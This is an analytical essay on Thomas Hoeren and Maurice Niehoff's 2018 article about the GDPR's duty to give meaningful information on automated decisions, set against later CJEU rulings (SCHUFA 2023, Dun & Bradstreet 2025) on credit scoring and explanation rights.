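# Thomas Hoeren and Maurice Niehoff on AI, data protection and the duty to explain automated decisions

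## The article and the legal question it addressed

*KI und Datenschutz – Begründungserfordernisse automatisierter Entscheidungen* ("AI and data protection: the duty to give reasons for automated decisions") is a 2018 law journal article by the German lawyers Thomas Hoeren and Maurice Niehoff. It examines a duty in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. A bank, insurer or public authority that lets a machine make decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Hoeren and Niehoff asked what this phrase requires when the machine is a neural network whose reasoning even its developers cannot follow.

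The article appeared on pages 47 to 66 of the first 2018 issue of the journal *Rechtswissenschaft*. Hoeren and Niehoff both worked at the Institute for Information, Telecommunications and Media Law at the University of Münster, Hoeren as director of its civil law department and Niehoff as a research assistant. They wrote before the GDPR applied and cited no rulings on it. They argued from its wording and purpose, from commentaries, and from German judgments on the older law.

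An English version, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection Law*, followed as chapter 6 of *AI in eHealth* (Cambridge University Press, 2022). In the book's introduction, *Mapping the Digital Healthcare Revolution*, Corrales Compagnucci, Wilson and colleagues (2022) described the chapter as a study of automated medical decisions and of trust between physicians and patients. But Hoeren and Niehoff discuss neither topic, and their examples are still credit checks and rejected applicants.

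The German and English versions differ on some points of law, and the German is safer to rely on. In German, Hoeren and Niehoff wrote that Article 22 of the GDPR differs only slightly from its model, Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. In English, they wrote that it "goes beyond" the directive because the directive had covered only disadvantageous or weighty measures. That reason is weak, since Article 22 also requires a weighty effect. The translation also contains errors. In German, they warned that a network may have used criteria that are *sachfremd*, or irrelevant to the matter, but the English calls these criteria "factual", which reverses the sense.

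### What the GDPR provides

Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose data someone processes, and the controller is the company, authority or person that decides why and how to process the data. Article 22(1) gives data subjects the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. How much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule is disputed.

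Article 22(2) contains three exceptions. A controller may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has explicitly consented. For contract and consent, Article 22(3) gives the data subject at least the right to demand that a human step in, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

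Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22(1) forbids such decisions or only gives people a right that they must invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, reported that most scholars saw a prohibition, but argued that it was a right. If it is a prohibition, a company outside the three exceptions breaks the law with its first automated decision, even a harmless one, whereas if it is a right, the company may continue until someone objects. The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted the majority view in December 2023. Hoeren and Niehoff speak of a ban but set the question aside in a footnote as secondary, which is fair because the duties to inform apply on either reading.

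Those duties interested them more than the ban, which they called a blunt sword on account of its exceptions. If the law lets automated decisions in, they reasoned, it must at least equip people to defend themselves. The GDPR contains three such provisions:

- Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the data subject. The information is due at the time of collection.
- Article 14(2)(g) applies when the data come from elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency. The information is due within a reasonable period, as a rule a month at most.
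- Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access. The data subject asks, and may do so at any time.

All three provisions require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and the "envisaged consequences" of the processing. Article 12(1) requires this information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

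The GDPR opens with 173 numbered recitals, in which the legislators give their reasons for the articles that follow. Recitals are not legally binding, as Thouvenin and colleagues note, but they help to establish what a provision is for. According to recital 63, people should have access to their data to check that the processing is lawful, and they should be able to learn the logic behind it. Trade secrets deserve protection, but not to the point where the person learns nothing. Recital 71 concerns automated decisions. It repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". None of the binding articles on automated decisions contains those words.

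### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two researchers at Oxford, wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation", which would let people ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about them. In their paper, *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, they also argued that an adequate explanation would at least have to show how the input data relate to the prediction, for example by making clear which features weighed most in it.

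Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied this the next year in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist ...*. They separated questions that Goodman and Flaxman had treated as one. An explanation can come before or after a decision, and it can concern either the system in general or a single decision. For example, a lender can explain its system in advance by telling every applicant that it weighs income, debts and payment history. It has to make a decision before it can explain that decision, for instance by telling an applicant that two unpaid bills were decisive.

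Hoeren and Niehoff read the GDPR as obliging the lender to give only the general account. They argued that Article 22(3) contains no right to an explanation and that the omission was deliberate, since the European Parliament's draft had included the right in the article itself and the final text kept it only in recital 71. In their view, Articles 13 and 14 do not create the right either, because the lender must give the information before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 is harder to reconcile with this position, since a person may well request access after a decision. They answered that it has the same wording as Articles 13 and 14 and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, so the duty should have the same content.

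Two replies appeared in the same journal, *International Data Privacy Law*, later in 2017. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that information is "meaningful" to a lay person if it enables that person to use his or her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a single decision. Most such systems are deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same output, so anyone with a full account of the system and the input data could work out the decision. In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists ...*, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé read Articles 13 to 15 and 22 together and derived a right to "legibility", meaning open and understandable information about how an algorithm is built and how the controller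 actually uses it.

The drafting history is the best evidence against a duty to explain automated decisions. The case against the duty is weakest on Article 15 and the right to contest, because people can do little with that right if they don't know why they were refused. The argument from determinism is convincing for a simple points table, where an applicant can add up the score, but much less so for a neural network, where a lay person would learn nothing from even a complete account of the system.

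### Neural networks and the black box

A neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Input neurons take in the data, which for a loan applicant might be income, age and number of open loans. Output neurons deliver the result, such as a probability of default. Each neuron in the hidden layers between them multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Training means adjusting the weights over many examples until the results come close to the right answers. The trained network may have millions of weights, and no single one corresponds to a reason that a person would recognise, so a developer can read them all and still not know why the network refused a loan.

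Hoeren and Niehoff call this condition a "black box", a term they credit to the American lawyer Frank Pasquale and his book *The Black Box Society* (2015). They use it both when a company keeps its method secret from the data subject and when the company itself does not understand what its system does. The difference matters in law because a court can order a company to reveal a secret method but cannot order it to explain a system that nobody understands.

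Hoeren and Niehoff's technical account is overstated in places. They write that deep learning (learning in networks with many layers) happens without any human intervention and that the number of layers grows as the system learns. Engineers usually choose the number of layers before training, and people have often labelled the training examples. They also write that the algorithm constantly develops itself further, so a data controller could not hand it over at all. Some systems do keep learning in use, but companies commonly fix a network's weights before deploying it and can then store and copy that version. The weights are still hard to interpret, which is enough to support the article's argument.

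### The thesis and its place in the dispute

Hoeren and Niehoff argue that the controller must tell the data subject which criteria led to the decision, clearly enough that the data subject can check and contest it. If the decision came from a neural network, the controller must, in their view, identify these criteria by a state-of-the-art method with the highest possible validity, though a good approximation is sufficient. The controller must also warn the data subject that errors deep inside the network remain possible.

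Hoeren and Niehoff called these criteria the *Kernkriterien*, or core criteria. They had in mind techniques such as LIME, which estimates after the fact which inputs mattered for one result. They thought that AI reopened the most contested question in German law on the subject, whether a controller must hand over the formula itself.

In the terms of the international dispute, this is an explanation of a single decision after the event, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had found missing from the GDPR. Hoeren and Niehoff cited the three scholars' paper more than once but never answered its main claim. They took from it the point that a request for access may come before, during or after the decision, because access depends on the data subject's initiative. The English chapter lacks this passage and the reference, and cites Malgieri and Comandé instead, on a different point. It therefore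 gives the conclusion without the step in the argument that makes an explanation after the decision possible.

The German article also has a problem with timing. Hoeren and Niehoff equate the "time of collection" in Articles 13 and 14 with the time of the decision. But a lender usually collects the data first and decides later, and only Article 13 ties the duty to collection anyway. Article 15 therefore supports their standard much better than the other two do. Otherwise they rely on purpose, arguing that people should be able to contest automated decisions and can do so only if they know what the decisions were based on. Selbst and Powles had argued in much the same way, although neither version of the article cites them.

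### Accompanying duties and fines

Before their conclusion, Hoeren and Niehoff briefly list further consequences of using automated decisions. Article 35(3)(a) requires a data protection impact assessment, an advance study of the risks, from anyone who systematically and extensively evaluates people by machine and bases significant decisions on the results. They expect this assessment to be difficult for a self-learning network, because the controller can hardly foresee how far it will develop. The assessment is easier for a network with fixed weights, because the controller can test it before use.

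Hoeren and Niehoff also mention the right to object under Article 21(1) as a supplement to the right of access, but it is narrower than they suggest. It exists only where the controller relies on a public task or on its own legitimate interests, so it does not cover processing based on a contract or on consent, two of the three grounds on which Article 22(2) permits automated decisions. A person who has consented can, however, withdraw that consent.

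Article 37 of the GDPR requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. Private companies must also appoint one if their core activities include regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale. Hoeren and Niehoff tie the authorities' duty to automated decisions, but it applies whether or not an authority automates its decisions. The only exception is for courts in their judicial work.

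Both versions of the article misstate the maximum fine for breaching Article 22 or the duties to inform. Hoeren and Niehoff give it as €20,000 or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, but Article 83(5) sets it at €20 million or, for a company, 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year if that is higher. Article 83(4) halves these limits, to €10 million or 2 per cent, for a controller that fails to carry out an impact assessment or appoint a data protection officer.

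## Which decisions count as automated, and the case of credit scoring

The duties to inform in Articles 13 to 15 refer to the automated decisions covered by Article 22, so a bank whose decisions fall outside Article 22 can argue that it need not explain their logic. The three provisions require the information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a wider duty but does not clearly create one. Whether a bank must explain a decision therefore depends largely on the meaning of "solely" in Article 22, and on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

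### The test of human involvement

A decision is clearly automated when software collects the data, evaluates them and issues the decision without human involvement. Classification is harder when the software works out the whole decision and an employee then puts it into effect without meaning to influence it. Hoeren and Niehoff argue that Article 22 still applies if the employee merely presses the "OK" button, because the provision would otherwise be useless. They cite the joint working party of the EU's data protection authorities, which had asked for human oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

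Human work on the network itself does not count either. In supervised learning, people train a network on examples whose right answers they already know. Hoeren and Niehoff compare this to maintenance and say it has no influence on the content of the decision. That goes too far, since the choice of examples shapes the criteria the network learns. But their conclusion is still right, because nobody who trained the network looked at this particular applicant. For Hoeren and Niehoff, the human must engage with the substance of the decision, not just agree with it.

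Hoeren and Niehoff derive this test from the purpose of Article 22. An algorithm applies set criteria and weights to a person's data, which reduces the person to a collection of inputs and disregards his or her individuality. They tie this concern to the German constitution's general freedom of action and right to control one's own data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would have been a better basis, because courts interpret an EU regulation in the light of EU law. The result is the same, though, as a guide to the current law, Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, starts from the Charter and also requires a real review. The employee must have room to decide differently and must actually use it. Random spot checks and sorting out obviously implausible cases are not enough.

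The test is hard to apply from the outside, because a clerk who follows the software in 98 of 100 cases may have examined every file or may have had no time to open any. Thomas Helbing treats a high rate of agreement as a sign of automation but not as proof, and suggests that companies require employees to give reasons whenever they follow the software's proposal. That would leave a record for a court to read, although employees under time pressure can write stock reasons.

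The question also arises outside banking. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the court classed several of their processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating fraud scores and deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud.

### Why the ban is a "blunt sword"

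Even with this strict test, Hoeren and Niehoff considered the ban largely ineffective because of its exceptions. Their scepticism fits the contract exception best. A lender has to assess an applicant before it can lend, so some decision is always necessary for the contract. On Thomas Helbing's reading, it does not matter that a human could have made that decision instead. The consent exception is narrower, because consent must refer expressly to full automation and is not freely given if the applicant has to accept the automated procedure to get the loan.

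None of the exceptions releases the lender from the duties to inform. Hoeren and Niehoff shifted the weight to those duties, but one must still first decide whether a decision is automated in the sense of Article 22. If it is not, neither the ban nor the clearest basis for an explanation applies. Their treatment of credit scoring shows how much this matters.

### Internal and external scoring

Scoring means using data about a person to calculate the probability that they will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. The articles of the GDPR do not mention scoring. Hoeren and Niehoff distinguish internal scoring, in which the score leads directly to a decision, from external scoring, in which a credit agency supplies the score to someone else.

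Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The lender uses internal scoring, meaning that its own software calculates her risk of default. The risk comes out at 12 per cent, above the lender's limit of 10 per cent, so the software automatically rejects her application. No human is involved between the score and the refusal, so Article 22 applies. The lender needs one of the three exceptions and must give her meaningful information about the logic involved. If it relies on contract or consent, it must also let her contest the refusal and have a human review it.

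If the lender buys the score from a credit agency, the agency may report the same 12 per cent, and a clerk at the lender may refuse the loan because of it. Hoeren and Niehoff call this external scoring and argue that Article 22 cannot cover it, because the agency has only prepared a decision. They say Article 22 protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone, not from having someone calculate probabilities about them. They conclude that the agency has to meet only the general conditions of the GDPR.

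Under their own test of human involvement, the lender has still made an automated decision if the clerk simply follows the score, and it owes the applicant an explanation. But the lender does not know how the agency arrived at 12 per cent, and the agency, which knows, owes her no explanation. Hoeren and Niehoff do not discuss this gap. They also overstate the exclusion, because a lender can feed an agency's score into software that refuses applicants without any clerk. The law professor Martini was more careful in *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* ("Algorithms as a challenge for the legal order", 2017). He too regarded a score as mere preparation, but he accepted that Article 22 applies where the score feeds into an automated decision with no human decision in between.

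### What section 31 of the BDSG adds

In Germany, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) governs scoring, and most of it comes from the older version of the act. Companies may use a score to decide on a contract only if the data behind it are "demonstrably relevant" to the predicted behaviour, on the basis of a scientifically recognised mathematical-statistical method. They may not use a score based on address data alone. Credit agencies may count an unpaid debt in a score only in certain cases, for example if a court has confirmed the debt in a final judgment or the debtor has expressly acknowledged it. They may also count an undisputed debt after two written reminders, if the debtor received a warning and at least four weeks have passed since the first reminder.

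Hoeren and Niehoff read section 31 broadly. They note that its wording does not limit it to credit, and that many AI systems produce probabilities that feed into business decisions. They argue that the section gives content to the GDPR's vague phrase "logic involved", because it requires a recognised method and puts the burden of proof on the company that uses the score. The EU's legislators had already called for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" in recital 71, so Hoeren and Niehoff see the shift in the burden of proof as section 31's added value. A supervisory authority could then ask the company for the parameters that prove the data is relevant.

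This argument is weaker than it looks, because Section 31 regulates whether a company may use a score, while the duty to inform the person comes from Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR. A lender could prove to the authority that every item of data is relevant and still tell the applicant nothing. The shift in the burden of proof also adds less than Hoeren and Niehoff suggest, since Article 5(2) already requires controllers to show that they follow the GDPR's basic principles, including fairness and accuracy. Section 31 does help an authority test the quality of a score.

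Hoeren and Niehoff also considered whether the GDPR allowed Germany to keep such a rule. The GDPR applies directly in all member states, and national law can deviate from it only where an "opening clause" leaves room for national rules. For internal scoring, they thought no such clause was necessary, because section 31 merely made Article 22 more specific. For external scoring, they relied on Articles 6(4) and 23(1)(e) together. Article 6(4) covers the use of data for a new purpose and allows for national laws that protect certain public interests, which under Article 23(1)(e) include a member state's important economic and financial interests. The German government had justified section 31 in these terms, arguing that credit checks protect consumers from too much debt and that scoring is the foundation of the German credit system.

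Martini had concluded that section 31 breaches EU law. Article 22(2)(b) lets national law authorise automated decisions, but he argued that it gives Germany no power to regulate scoring, because a score is not yet a decision. In his view, Article 6(1)(e), on tasks in the public interest, gives no such power either, because it concerns specific public tasks and credit agencies serve private business. If a benefit to the economy as a whole were enough, he argued, companies could justify almost any processing this way and the system of the GDPR would collapse.

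Hoeren and Niehoff replied that a functioning economy is a public interest, partly because it generates taxes, and that the GDPR's many opening clauses invite national rules. This answers only part of the objection. Martini was writing about different provisions, but his worry about a justification without limits applies equally to theirs. Article 6(4) is also an odd basis for a general rule on scoring, because it concerns a change of purpose, and a lender that collects an applicant's data to assess her credit has not changed the purpose.

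### The SCHUFA judgment of 2023

For years, companies assumed that Article 22 did not apply if a human took the last step, as Noguera recalls in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union removed much of the basis for this assumption in a case very similar to the second version of the example above.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020.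 She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision.

The Court said yes, on a condition. Calculating the score is an automated decision by the agency if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges went through three requirements:

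- There must be a decision. The Court read this term broadly, partly because recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure", and held that it can include the result of a credit calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score by profiling, so this point was not in dispute.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low, and that was enough.

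The Court also relied on the gap that Hoeren and Niehoff had left open. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, the person could not demand the information under Article 15(1)(h) from the agency, and the bank would generally not have it. This strong argument rests on the same concern for effective rights that Hoeren and Niehoff stress elsewhere in their article.

Hoeren and Niehoff's exclusion of external scoring is therefore wrong as a general rule, including for the classic credit scoring they had in mind. It still holds where the score carries little weight. If the clerk in the example examines the applicant's income, debts and circumstances and regularly lends to people with poor scores, the agency has only prepared a decision. Hoeren and Niehoff asked whether a human decision comes between the score and the outcome, but the Court considered how much the score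 determines the outcome in practice. The judgment does not directly confirm their view of the employee who only presses "OK", because the Court treated the agency's scoring as the automated decision and did not have to rule on how closely a bank clerk must check. But it gives their main thesis considerable support, because it extends the duty to explain to the company that knows how the score came about.

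Thomas Helbing reports criticism that the Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". Some agencies now contractually require their customers not to give the score a decisive role. Such a clause makes little difference if clerks still refuse everyone below the limit, because the Court's test concerns what the lender actually does. Noguera expects the ruling to affect insurance, housing, health and employment as well. By the same reasoning, a recruitment firm that ranks applicants by computer could be making automated decisions if employers rarely look below the top of the list.

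The Court left the decision on section 31 to the judges in Wiesbaden but gave them strict instructions. A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision. Member states also may not add their own conditions where a company relies on consent, a contract or its legitimate interests. The Wiesbaden court already had serious doubts about section 31, because it regulates only the use of a score and not its calculation. The section's wording also raises doubts, since it grants none of the three rights and refers only in general terms to compliance with data protection law.

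The ruling weakens the reasoning of both sides in the German dispute. Martini's argument about Article 22(2)(b) assumed that a score is not a decision, which is no longer true of scores that determine the outcome. His conclusion may still be right, for the reasons that troubled the Wiesbaden court. The Court did not discuss Articles 6(4) and 23, on which Hoeren and Niehoff had relied, but its limits on additional national conditions make their argument hard to sustain. If section 31 is invalid as an authorisation and no other exception applies, an agency whose scores determine the outcome is violating the ban.

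### Where the law stands in December 2026

The German government tried to settle the matter with a new section 37a of the BDSG. The draft would have barred agencies from using data from social networks and from scoring people purely by analysing their bank accounts, and widened the duties to inform. It lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term because the Bundestag does not carry unfinished bills over into the next one. Section 31 therefore remains in force, though Thomas Helbing doubts that it is compatible with EU law.

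On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies and authorities may make them. It would also state that the contract exception applies even if a human could have made the decision, which Thomas Helbing's guide already treats as the law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from the general ban, but the change is smaller than this suggests because the list would keep the three existing exceptions. The change would mainly make automated lending safer for banks, and the duties to inform would then matter even more.

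The member states soon moved away from the plan. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report by the civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, as MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June. The member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks on a final text can begin only when the Parliament has a position too. On 25 October it still had none, and more than 1,000 amendments were under consideration, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). For now, Article 22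 applies in its original wording, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in 2023.

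## What the person must be told: formula, principle or criteria

Hoeren and Niehoff interpret "meaningful information about the logic involved" in light of the duty's purpose, which is to let people contest the decision. They infer that a person needs as full a view of the decision as possible, whereas most German lawyers at the time thought much less was enough.

### The prevailing view in 2018

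On the prevailing view, a credit agency had to explain the principle behind a score but could keep the formula secret. One argument for this view relied on translations of recital 63. The German text adds little to the wording of Article 15, but the French version refers to the logic that underlies the processing ("sous-tend"), and the Dutch version uses a similar phrase. Ehmann, who wrote on Article 15 in a leading commentary, concluded that the controller has to disclose only this underlying logic. This argument is weak because, if a score is a weighted sum, the formula is the underlying logic, so the French wording doesn't settle whether the agency must disclose it.

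The commentators' stronger argument was trade secrecy, and they had a precedent for it. On 28 January 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (case VI ZR 156/13) rejected a woman's claim to see SCHUFA's score formula. Although the old BDSG required an agency to explain comprehensibly how a score had come about in the individual case, the court held that SCHUFA's interest in secrecy outweighed her interest in transparency. SCHUFA could also withhold the weights of the individual factors and the comparison groups, meaning the groups of similar people whose past behaviour the score reflects. Commentators applied this result to the GDPR, although the court had interpreted a German provision that the GDPR later displaced.

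Hoeren and Niehoff quote an earlier ruling by the higher regional court in Nuremberg, which made the same point by saying that comprehensible does not mean recalculable. They wrongly date this ruling to 2013 and wrongly describe the Nuremberg court as the lower court in the Federal Court's case. The Nuremberg court ruled in October 2012, and a journal printed the decision the following year. The Federal Court's case came from the courts in Gießen.

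### Is a formula still secret without its source code?

Hoeren and Niehoff gave two replies to the argument from trade secrets. One, which is sound, was that a company cannot simply invoke its secrets, because recital 63 does not let secrecy block all information. Someone has to weigh the interests in each case, and the company may then have to hand over the algorithm.

Their other, bolder reply was that disclosing an algorithm does not endanger a trade secret at all. In their view, even someone who knew the rules, the program steps and the weights could not exploit them without the source code that turns the algorithm into working software.

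A simple linear score shows why this is wrong. Suppose a lender calculates

s = 50 + 4a − 15b − 3c,

where a is the length of the applicant's credit history in years, b the number of unpaid bills and c the number of loan applications in the past year. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 60. An applicant with six years of history, one unpaid bill and two recent applications gets 50 + 24 − 15 − 6 = 53 points and no loan. Anyone who knows these four numbers can type them into a spreadsheet and score other people in the same way. The source code would add nothing, because the valuable part is the weights, which an agency has to derive from a large number of past loans.

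Such weights can easily meet the definition in the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, which requires that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The argument is no stronger for a neural network, since a competitor who had its structure and all its weights could run it with standard software. Hoeren and Niehoff would have done better to accept that the formula is a secret and argue only about when a company must disclose it anyway.

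### From the formula to the core criteria

Hoeren and Niehoff reconsidered what the person must be told when the system is a self-learning network, because the company may be unable to state even the principle. They considered the GDPR too "one-dimensional" for such systems, so they judged each possible disclosure by the purpose of the duty to explain.

They first rejected two easier solutions. One was for the controller to disclose the network in its original state, before it had learned anything. Secrecy would then matter less, because the company no longer uses that version. But the trained network probably applies quite different weights and criteria, so the applicant would learn nothing about the logic behind the decision to refuse her.

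The controller could also describe the training data. Hoeren and Niehoff objected that the hidden layers develop independently of those data. This is incorrect, because training on the data sets the weights. A better objection is that a description of thousands of earlier borrowers does not explain why the network refused this applicant, although it may help an authority find bias.

Hoeren and Niehoff therefore settled on explaining the individual decision. They borrowed a comparison from a slide presentation by D. Larko, who said that we can understand why a person made a decision without understanding how a brain works. Similarly, a lender would have to explain only the criteria that led to the result, not the network. They suggested that for a failed credit check these might be "unemployed", "debts" and "SCHUFA entry". The applicant can then check whether she is unemployed and whether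 the criteria are relevant to the decision. They accepted an approximation because no technique could fully trace a network's decision and because they did not want data protection law to block innovation.

This is a sensible standard for finding mistakes. In the linear example, the lender would name the unpaid bill, and the applicant could prove that she had paid it. The standard is less helpful for showing how much each criterion mattered. Without the unpaid bill, she would have scored 68 and received the loan, but without the two loan applications, she would have scored 59 and still been refused. A list of criteria alone does not show this difference, and Hoeren and Niehoff did not ask for weights or a comparison with other possible results.

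### When the information is due

Hoeren and Niehoff say that the time of collection coincides with the decision, but this is wrong for Article 13, even if an online lender decides within seconds. When the applicant enters her data, the lender can tell her only which factors it generally uses.

Their reading is more plausible for credit agencies, although they had placed external scoring outside Article 22. Under Article 14(3)(c), an agency that intends to pass data on must inform the person by the time it first does so. The Court of Justice has held that Article 14 also covers data a controller generates itself, which should include a score. Since the 2023 judgment, the score can itself be the automated decision. If an agency calculates it on request and sends it to a bank immediately, the deadline for informing the person falls at practically the same time as the decision.

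In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority found that a company had violated a man's rights by automatically calculating a "RiskIndicator" about him and passing it on. According to the redacted decision, which the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published, the company had breached Articles 14(2)(g), 15 and 22 because it had not told him about the automated decision or explained its logic. But the finding does not settle whether a notice under Article 14 must give the reasons for the individual score.

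### The German camps

German scholars have disagreed about how much of the system a controller must reveal. Martini, Paal and Hennemann, and Kumkar and Roth-Isigkeit considered a general description sufficient, such as one covering the parameters and basic structure. Roßnagel and Mester wanted companies to disclose the algorithm, and Dix wanted them to disclose the weights. Franck called for both the algorithm and an explanation, arguing that a decision tree or source code would overwhelm the average person. Most scholars on both sides opposed disclosing the source code.

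They also disagreed about whether Article 15 gives people a right to learn the reasons for a particular decision. Dix and Franck thought it did, while Martini and Wischmeyer thought it covered only how the system works in general. Mester and Franck read the words "at least in those cases" as extending the duty to explain the logic to some decisions that are not fully automated. Martini rejected this extension.

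Hoeren and Niehoff take a position between these camps. They agree with Dix and Franck that the person should learn the reasons for the particular decision. They share the narrower camp's focus on fully automated decisions, and they do not require disclosure of the formula for neural networks. For conventional algorithms they are closer to Roßnagel, whom they cite, because they think the formula may have to be disclosed in some cases. Few later works discuss the article, so this placement is based on its arguments rather than on a debate with its critics.

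### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading authority on these questions is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. The information she had received also showed that her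 credit standing was very good, the opposite of the assessment that had cost her the contract.

CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

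Like the German commentators, the Court began by comparing language versions, but it read the duty more broadly than they did. It noted that the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, to "relevant" in the Romanian and to "important" in the Spanish and Polish, and it treated these senses as complementary. Where the English has "logic", the Czech and Polish versions also use words for "procedure" and "principles". The Court concluded that the duty covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to reach a specific result.

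The Court agreed with Hoeren and Niehoff about the purpose of Article 15(1)(h). Its main aim in such cases is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also drew on recital 71 and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. This contradicts Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, as well as Martini and Wischmeyer, who held that people can demand only a general account. The ruling also supplies the step that Hoeren and Niehoff had largely passed over.

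The Court of Justice held that a company cannot meet its duty to explain by sending a customer a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The German courts had protected the formula because it was secret, whereas the Court of Justice objected that most people would not understand it. The judgment therefore does not entitle a company to conceal a weight that a lay person would understand.

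The explanation must enable the person to understand which of his or her data the controller used and how. The Court referred to guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities, under which the controller should find simple ways to convey the criteria behind the decision. This is close to the core criteria, but the Court went further by suggesting that the Vienna court could find it sufficient if the agency told CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. In the linear example, the lender would tell the applicant that she would have received the loan if she had not had the unpaid bill. Hoeren and Niehoff cite the 2017 paper by Wachter and others that proposed such "counterfactual" explanations, but only for its list of the purposes of explanations.

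The judgment and the article are in tension over approximation. The Court requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" and says that complexity does not release the controller from this duty. Hoeren and Niehoff allow the controller to estimate the criteria with a second method and warn that other criteria may have played a role. The Court did not have to decide whether that is enough, because nothing in the case suggested that Dun & Bradstreet could not understand its own system. If the estimated criteria were wrong, the explanation would hardly satisfy the judgment, even with a clear warning.

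On trade secrets, Hoeren and Niehoff had called for balancing the interests in each case but had not specified who should do it. The Court of Justice of the European Union later ruled that a controller that invokes a trade secret or other people's data must hand the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Companies can no longer judge their own claims, which makes secrecy much less convenient for them. National law may not decide the outcome in advance, so Austria could not keep its rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret.

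### How German courts have applied the judgment

Commentators quickly agreed on the minimum that companies must explain. Blasek (2025) summarized it in slides for a German conference: companies do not have to disclose the algorithm, but they must make the procedure and principles understandable. But German courts have reached very different conclusions about what a credit agency must tell people.

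In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth ruled on 29 April 2025 for a woman who had applied to several banks for consumer loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000, and been refused every time. The scoring agency had to tell her which data it had used for each score and how much each item had counted. To show this, it had to state what the score would have been without that item. If several similar items made no difference individually, the agency had to leave them out together and report the result. The court did not accept trade secrecy as an obstacle and awarded her €3,000 in damages.

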